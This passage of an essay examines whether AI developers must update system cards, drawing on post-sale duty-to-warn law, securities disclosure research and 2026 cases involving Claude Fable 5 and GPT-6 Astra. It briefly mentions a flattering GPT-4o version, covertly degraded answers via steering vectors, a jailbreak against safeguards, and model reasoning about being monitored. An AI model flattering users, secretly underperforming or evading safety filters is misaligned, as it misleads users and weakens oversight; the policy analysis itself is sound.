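European fines don't seem to have changed much so far. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, collected data on 3.03 million Hugging Face models about a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Of these models, 66.4% had a model card, including cards with almost no content. Mentions of the AI Act were rare, and those in cards were mostly about who was responsible for complying, not how anyone complied. Some assigned responsibility to downstream users.

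Many model cards may contain no safety results for a modifier to inherit. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study by Mamirov and others, who scored 100 model cards against one of the Act's lists of required documentation. The cards usually included technical details, but safety information was largely missing.

### Warnings given in advance

The original developer should say at release, in a sentence or two, that the model's safety results may not hold after fine-tuning. EU law will require something similar for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a third party that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider, and the original provider must, where relevant, tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system can fail. The tendency of refusals to weaken under further training is arguably a known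 limitation of most current models.

The warning "Results may differ for modified versions" is true but gives a hospital that fine-tunes the model little reason to act. A more useful warning, with figures invented for this example, would be: "We fine-tuned this model on five harmless datasets, and its refusal rate fell from 98% to between 71% and 94%. Test your own version." The hospital would then know that the drop can be large, but it couldn't predict its own model's refusal rate from that range, because its data would be different and the size of the drop depends partly on chance.

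*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* argues that when a company keeps retraining a system, the declared accuracy should describe the training recipe, because a figure for one trained version doesn't describe the next. For recipes like those it examined, a full audit took minutes to hours of computation, and access was a bigger obstacle than computation. A developer could help with access by running its refusal test on modified versions that others submit and returning only the scores, so that nobody could train a model on the questions.

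Whether a warning fulfills the developer's duty depends on what else the developer knows and can do. In the stranger's case, a warning should normally be enough. It limits the 98% figure to the model the developer tested, and a developer that has never heard of the altered version can't say anything more specific about it. People who download that version may never see the warning if the stranger leaves it out, but that is a reason to expect him to include it.

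In the hospital's case, a general warning is a poor substitute for a test the developer could easily run. If the developer has already run the test and seen the refusal rate fall to 70%, the warning is plainly inadequate, and the developer should give the hospital that figure. A warning about fine-tuning barely helps the tutoring firm, because the provider itself changed the model. The firm needs to know that the alias has pointed to a different model since last night.

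A clear warning also makes it harder for whoever modifies the model to claim ignorance later. A hospital that read the warning before training the model can't easily say it had no reason to doubt its assistant's refusals. A stranger who deletes the warning but keeps the 98% figure is much closer to recklessness than one who never saw the warning.

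## How a correction should be made, and the case against a duty

Suppose a developer writes in its January system card that all outputs pass through a filter, then removes the filter from one product in June. It can deal with the outdated sentence in several ways, which differ mainly in whether they reach those who relied on it, such as a hospital that switched off its own filter.

| Form of correction | Someone who reads the card later | Someone who has already relied on it |
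|---|---|---|
| Replace the text silently | Sees the new text | Hears nothing |
| Revise the text, add a dated changelog and keep the old version online | Sees the new text and what changed | Learns of it only if he comes back to check |
| Publish an addendum, a separate document that supplements the card | Sees it only if the card links to it | Learns of it only if he finds it |
| Write to customers | Hears nothing | Learns of it if the developer has his address |
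| Withdraw the claim | No longer sees the claim | Hears nothing unless the developer announces the withdrawal |
| Reverse the change | Reads a card that is true again | Has the filter back, even if he never reads anything |

Silent replacement also destroys evidence. If a patient's family asks the hospital why it turned off its own filter, the hospital will want to cite the January sentence, but the developer's website will no longer show it.

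A changelog solves that problem, but hardly anyone rereads a 200-page document to see whether it has changed, so the hospital also needs an email. An email sent in June won't reach a clinic that signs up and first reads the card in August, so the developer will usually have to both correct the card, with a changelog, and email existing customers.

Withdrawing a claim makes sense when a developer no longer trusts a figure but doesn't yet have a better one. The developer could replace "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests" with a note that it withdrew the figure on June 5 and is repeating the test.

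OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o. A rollback protects even customers who don't notice it, but people who acted on that version's answers still need to know what was wrong with them.

### Who should get a notice

American courts have faced a similar question about dangerous products. In 1982 John Lewis bought a used snow blower, made by Ariens in 1966, from a friend's sister. Studies published in 1971 and 1975 had described accidents with such machines and recommended warnings. In 1988 Lewis slipped while using the snow blower, his hand went into the discharge chute, and he lost four fingers. A trial judge held that Ariens should have warned him about the dangers the studies described, and awarded him $410,000.

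The highest court in Massachusetts reversed that award in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001). It accepted that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn people after a sale, and adopted the test in section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under section 10, a seller must give a warning if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions:

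1. The seller knows about a substantial danger to people or property from the product, or ought to know about it.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume they don't know about the risk.
3. The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Lewis failed on the second condition. The court called him a "member of a universe too diffuse and too large" for a manufacturer to identify. A warning sent in the 1970s wouldn't have helped him anyway, because he didn't yet own the machine.

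Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) reports that many states recognize some version of this duty, but a federal appeals court predicted in 1998 that Nebraska would not.

Section 10 differs from the duty to update in two useful ways. It doesn't depend on anything the seller said, so a developer that had never published a system card could still owe a warning. It also covers what the seller should have known, so a seller gains less by not looking for risks.

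Suppose a developer retrains a hosted model and finds that it now answers questions about lethal doses. The case of the hospital that uses the model at night meets all four conditions: patients could die, the developer has the hospital's account details, the hospital can turn its filter back on within hours of being emailed, and sending the email costs almost nothing. The Restatement describes the costs of finding users years after a sale as "often daunting", but a company that bills its customers every month already has their contact details.

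A person who downloaded the weights two years ago and left no contact details is more like Lewis. So is a clinic that gets the model through a reseller, unless the developer can ask the reseller to pass the warning on. The lower appeals court in Lewis's case suggested that a manufacturer might have to warn even secondhand buyers, through the internet and the press, if a danger was urgent and affected enough people.

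If the retraining had only made the model worse at writing code, section 10 would not normally require a notice, because nobody's safety or property would be at risk. A changelog entry would probably be enough. The Massachusetts court also made clear that a seller doesn't have to tell owners about safety improvements, so a developer wouldn't owe its existing customers a warning just because it had released a safer model.

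A court might not apply section 10 to AI, because the law on when software counts as a "product" is still unsettled. The comparison is also imperfect in a way that favors customers, because a developer can change a hosted model overnight, while Ariens couldn't alter a snow blower it had already sold. It seems fair to expect at least as much notice from a seller that created the danger after the sale.

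### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic revised a system card within two days of publishing it, after a dispute over a safeguard that users couldn't see.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It wrote in the model's card that it had added safeguards against people using the model to develop rival frontier models, for example by designing the systems that train them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the passage the next day. When the filters for cybersecurity or biology detected a forbidden request, an older model would answer and the user would be told. But the new safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less well. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes some of the methods, including modifying the prompt and using steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity while it runs.

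According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether his request was in that 0.03% or the model wasn't good at his problem.

Many readers would have missed the passage. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes this part of the safety story as "under the fold" in the system card. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn" but described only three, for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). It said it would tell users whenever one of these redirected a request. The post referred readers to the card for Anthropic's wider set of safeguards, but someone who read only the post would have concluded that every new safeguard was visible. That makes the post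 look a good deal like a half-truth.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguards visible. Anthropic apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

The original card was true on June 9 and became untrue when Anthropic changed the safeguards, so the revision Anthropic published on June 11 was an update in the strict sense. Anthropic rewrote the description to say that in its apps these requests now go to an Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. For businesses that connect their own software, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason. In the changelog, Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier version had described different safeguards and listed the sections it had changed.

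The correction was quick, and much better than replacing the text silently. But the changelog entry doesn't mention what caused the outcry, which was that users couldn't see the first safeguards. Anthropic removed the original description but kept a section on model welfare, where it says that the first safeguards "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that early prototypes seemed to distress the model. Readers could read all of this and still not realize that Anthropic had planned to give some users worse answers without telling them. To find the original wording, they would have to go to Willison, Mowshowitz or an old copy of the card.

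The revision also did little for people whose work the hidden safeguards had affected between June 9 and June 11. They would need to know which answers to redo, and Anthropic could have told them that only by messaging them directly. Anthropic didn't add a dated note about the change to the launch post either, although it had added one on June 9 to say which company developed some viruses used in a test. It later put a notice at the top of the same page when it temporarily suspended access to the model, so it could easily have reached the post's readers.

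Two weeks later, on June 25, Anthropic corrected the card's executive summary, which had described the risk from misaligned models as "low" although the full assessment was "very low". Anyone who had kept the first copy of the June card and read only the summaries would have seen "low" in both June and September, and missed the increase.

### OpenAI's changelog for GPT-6 Astra

The change log for GPT-6 Astra is a good current example, mainly because OpenAI gives its reason for each change. On September 9, 2026, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified how its alignment tests related to the model's training and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Astra had not changed and the results were accurate, but OpenAI was limiting a conclusion that readers might have drawn from them.

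The same day, it renamed a section about the model's reasoning on how people will grade or monitor it, and said it had removed a chart that caused confusion and added examples. On September 22, after updating some of its alignment tests, it added a note to the main text and reported Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. This is better than replacing the old scores with scores from a different test, which might lead a buyer to think the model had changed.

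The log also has gaps. OpenAI's entry about Astra's corrected HealthBench scores leaves out the original scores, so a hospital that wants to know whether the error was large enough to affect its decision has to find an earlier copy.

OpenAI publishes addenda for models that it updates without renaming. Its *Deployment safety* page lists one as "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card: October 29, 2026 Update", so a reader can see which card it belongs to and when the update came out. However, the reader has to visit that page or follow a link from the original card to find the addendum.

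### Whether developers would publish less

The most serious objection to a duty to update is that it penalizes companies for disclosing information, because it applies only to what they have published. Laws already require some of these documents, but much of a 200-page system card is voluntary, and a developer could respond to a new duty by cutting the voluntary material.

In *On the Disclosure of Half-Truths and the Duty to Update*, Beyer and Dye (2023) studied this problem with a mathematical model of a company and its investors. A manager receives one piece of information about the company's value in each of two periods and decides what to reveal. He wants to keep the share price as high as possible at all times. Investors are rational, so they take into account that he may be hiding something.

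Beyer and Dye found that a duty to update doesn't change what a manager reveals in the first period but leads him to reveal more later. They also found that managers disclose a wider range of information when the law bans half-truths. Kinni (2023), in *When It Comes to Half-Truths, No News Is Bad News*, quotes Beyer's explanation that removing the option of a half-truth "makes any disclosure more credible". Investors who trust an announcement more will pay more for moderately good news, so managers have more reason to share it.

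A simplified example, which is not from the paper, suggests why the duty doesn't discourage the first announcement. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 after that announcement. The company will then receive good news that adds $10 a share, bad news that subtracts $10 a share, or no news, with equal probability.

With a duty to update, the company announces whatever it learns. Its share price ends up at $110 if the news is good, $90 if it is bad and $100 if there is none. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average price is $100. Without the duty, the company announces only good news. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether there was bad news or no news, so they value the shares at $95, halfway between $90 and $100. The price is then $110 a third of the time and $95 the rest of the time, which also averages $100. So on average the company loses nothing when a court imposes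 the duty.

The result depends heavily on investors being suspicious of silence. Suppose instead that investors who hear nothing assume nothing has happened and keep valuing the shares at $100. Without a duty, the average price is then about $103, so the duty costs the company about $3 a share and gives it some reason to say less at the start.

Readers of system cards are probably closer to this second group. A hospital that reads a card once and hears nothing for six months is unlikely to lower its opinion of the model a little each week. So the finding offers only limited reassurance about AI documents, and Beyer told Kinni that she was reluctant to base policy on the models, partly because real investors may not be fully rational. The extra $3 also comes entirely from people who overpay because nobody told them the bad news. A company may stay silent to keep that money, but its wish to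 do so is a poor argument against the duty.

Two other assumptions in the model fit AI developers badly. The first is that information arrives without anyone seeking it. A developer mostly learns about its AI system by choosing to test it, so a duty could discourage testing as well as publishing. The second is that the manager cares only about the share price. Developers have other reasons to publish, including customers who ask for test results before they buy and staff researchers who want to share their work.

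The Fable case offers some evidence on both sides. Anthropic was criticized for what it had voluntarily disclosed, and another company might conclude that Anthropic should have left the passage out. But people were angry about the hidden safeguard, not about a late update, so having no duty to update wouldn't have spared Anthropic any of that criticism.

Developers are more likely to respond to a duty to update by writing vaguely than by publishing nothing. Courts generally don't require companies to update vague statements, so a developer's lawyers might change "all outputs pass through a filter" to "we use a range of safeguards". Customers would lose useful information. Buyers with enough bargaining power could insist on the specific sentence in their contracts, but a small clinic that signs up online could not.

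### Whether constant revision buries what matters

A developer that reported every change would produce a changelog nobody could use. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* records that OpenAI edited its GPT-5.5 card on July 11, 2026 only to change the related announcements at the bottom of the page. Anthropic's changelog for June 11 begins with entries on a contributor's credit, mislabeled figures and American spelling, and lists the new safeguards last.

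Much of this problem is layout. Anthropic could have put the safeguards first and the spelling corrections under a separate heading. But a developer also has to decide which changes deserve an update, and securities lawyers have thought about that for longer.

*Updating the Duty to Update*, Pyun's student note in the Columbia Business Law Review, defends the duty for listed companies but makes three proposals to narrow it. Critics fear that a broad duty would turn periodic reporting into continuous reporting.

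Pyun would first simplify the test for which statements the duty applies to. Some courts ask whether a statement is still "alive" in investors' minds, and some also ask whether it concerned a fundamental change in the company. She thinks the first question already covers the second, so courts should ask only the first.

Her second proposal is that an investor should have to show that both the original statement and the later news were material. She applies this to Orexigen, which was testing an obesity drug. In March 2015 it reported unexpectedly good effects on the heart, based on the first quarter of a trial, and its shares surged. Weeks later, with half the trial complete, the benefit had disappeared, but Orexigen didn't say so. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue even though the first results were "still technically accurate". The court didn't make clear whether Orexigen had failed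 to update its statement or to correct it. Under Pyun's test, the investors would point to the jump in the share price after the first results and the alleged fall when the later ones came out.

Finally, she wants the SEC to write rules that list which statements companies must keep current, which events require an update, and how soon the update is due. Companies would then know their obligations in advance instead of learning them from a lawsuit.

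A developer can't use the share price to judge a single sentence in a system card, but it can still ask Pyun's two questions: did buyers care about the original sentence, and would they care about the news? The answer to both is no for the spelling changes in Anthropic's card and yes for the Fable safeguards, as the reaction showed. If the sales team quotes a sentence to hospitals, buyers almost certainly cared about it. Her third proposal resembles what the EU's Code of Practice already does for reports to regulators, and a developer could publish a similar list for its customers.

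The double test could miss some important changes. Perhaps no buyer paid attention to the January card's remark that the model had never helped anyone plan a poisoning, because they all took it for granted. If the remark stops being true, customers still need to know. The post-sale duty to warn would cover this case, since it depends on the danger and not on what the seller once said.

### Whether corrections help attackers

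Some corrections would show criminals where a system is weak. Suppose a developer states on its website that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests, and a researcher later shows the developer a trick that gets past the filter nine times out of ten. Publishing the trick would be reckless, but leaving the 99% figure on the website would mislead customers who depend on the filter.

The developer can do both by withdrawing the figure at once, repairing the filter, and then publishing the new figure with as much detail as is safe. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress toward a universal jailbreak (a method that would defeat the safeguards in general), but the post didn't describe the method.

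Attackers can tell even from a withdrawal that there is something to find. If the repair will take two days, waiting for it seems reasonable. If no repair is expected, waiting leaves hospitals exposed for as long as the problem lasts, and the developer should at least privately warn the customers most at risk. Section 10 allows for this judgment, because the burden of a warning can include the harm it might cause.

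This objection is much weaker when the developer has removed a safeguard on purpose. An attacker will discover that the filter is gone as soon as he asks a forbidden question, but the hospital never asks such questions and may not find out until a patient asks one.

### Whether a new card at each release is enough

Developers release models so often that the next system card may seem to be the only update readers need. Anthropic published a card for Fable 5 on June 9 and one for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 84 days later. Readers who want current information can read the newest card, and the developer can put its effort into one careful document.

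For test results this is mostly right, since each card reports on its own model. But safeguards change between releases. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguards on Fable 5 two days after launch. Constantin (2026) reported on August 7, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In June, Anthropic wrote that Fable would pass "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to an older model. That was probably no longer true after the August change, although the company had warned that the arrangement was only "for the time being".

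Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), which covered the September release, gave the same 85% figure for medical and biology questions and reported a cut of roughly 60% in cybersecurity interventions for some users. If the biology figure refers to the August change, someone who waited for the new release heard about it 25 days late. During that time, a biologist would have missed out on easier work, and someone who relied on the blocks to protect against misuse would have been wrong about them.

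A new card is also of little use to people who stay on the old model. On August 6, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of its coding tool, Codex, kept the earlier version under the same name. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* calls the two versions "July" and "August" so that readers can tell which results apply to them. If OpenAI had then loosened a safeguard in Codex, people still using the July version would not have learned of it from a card for the August version.
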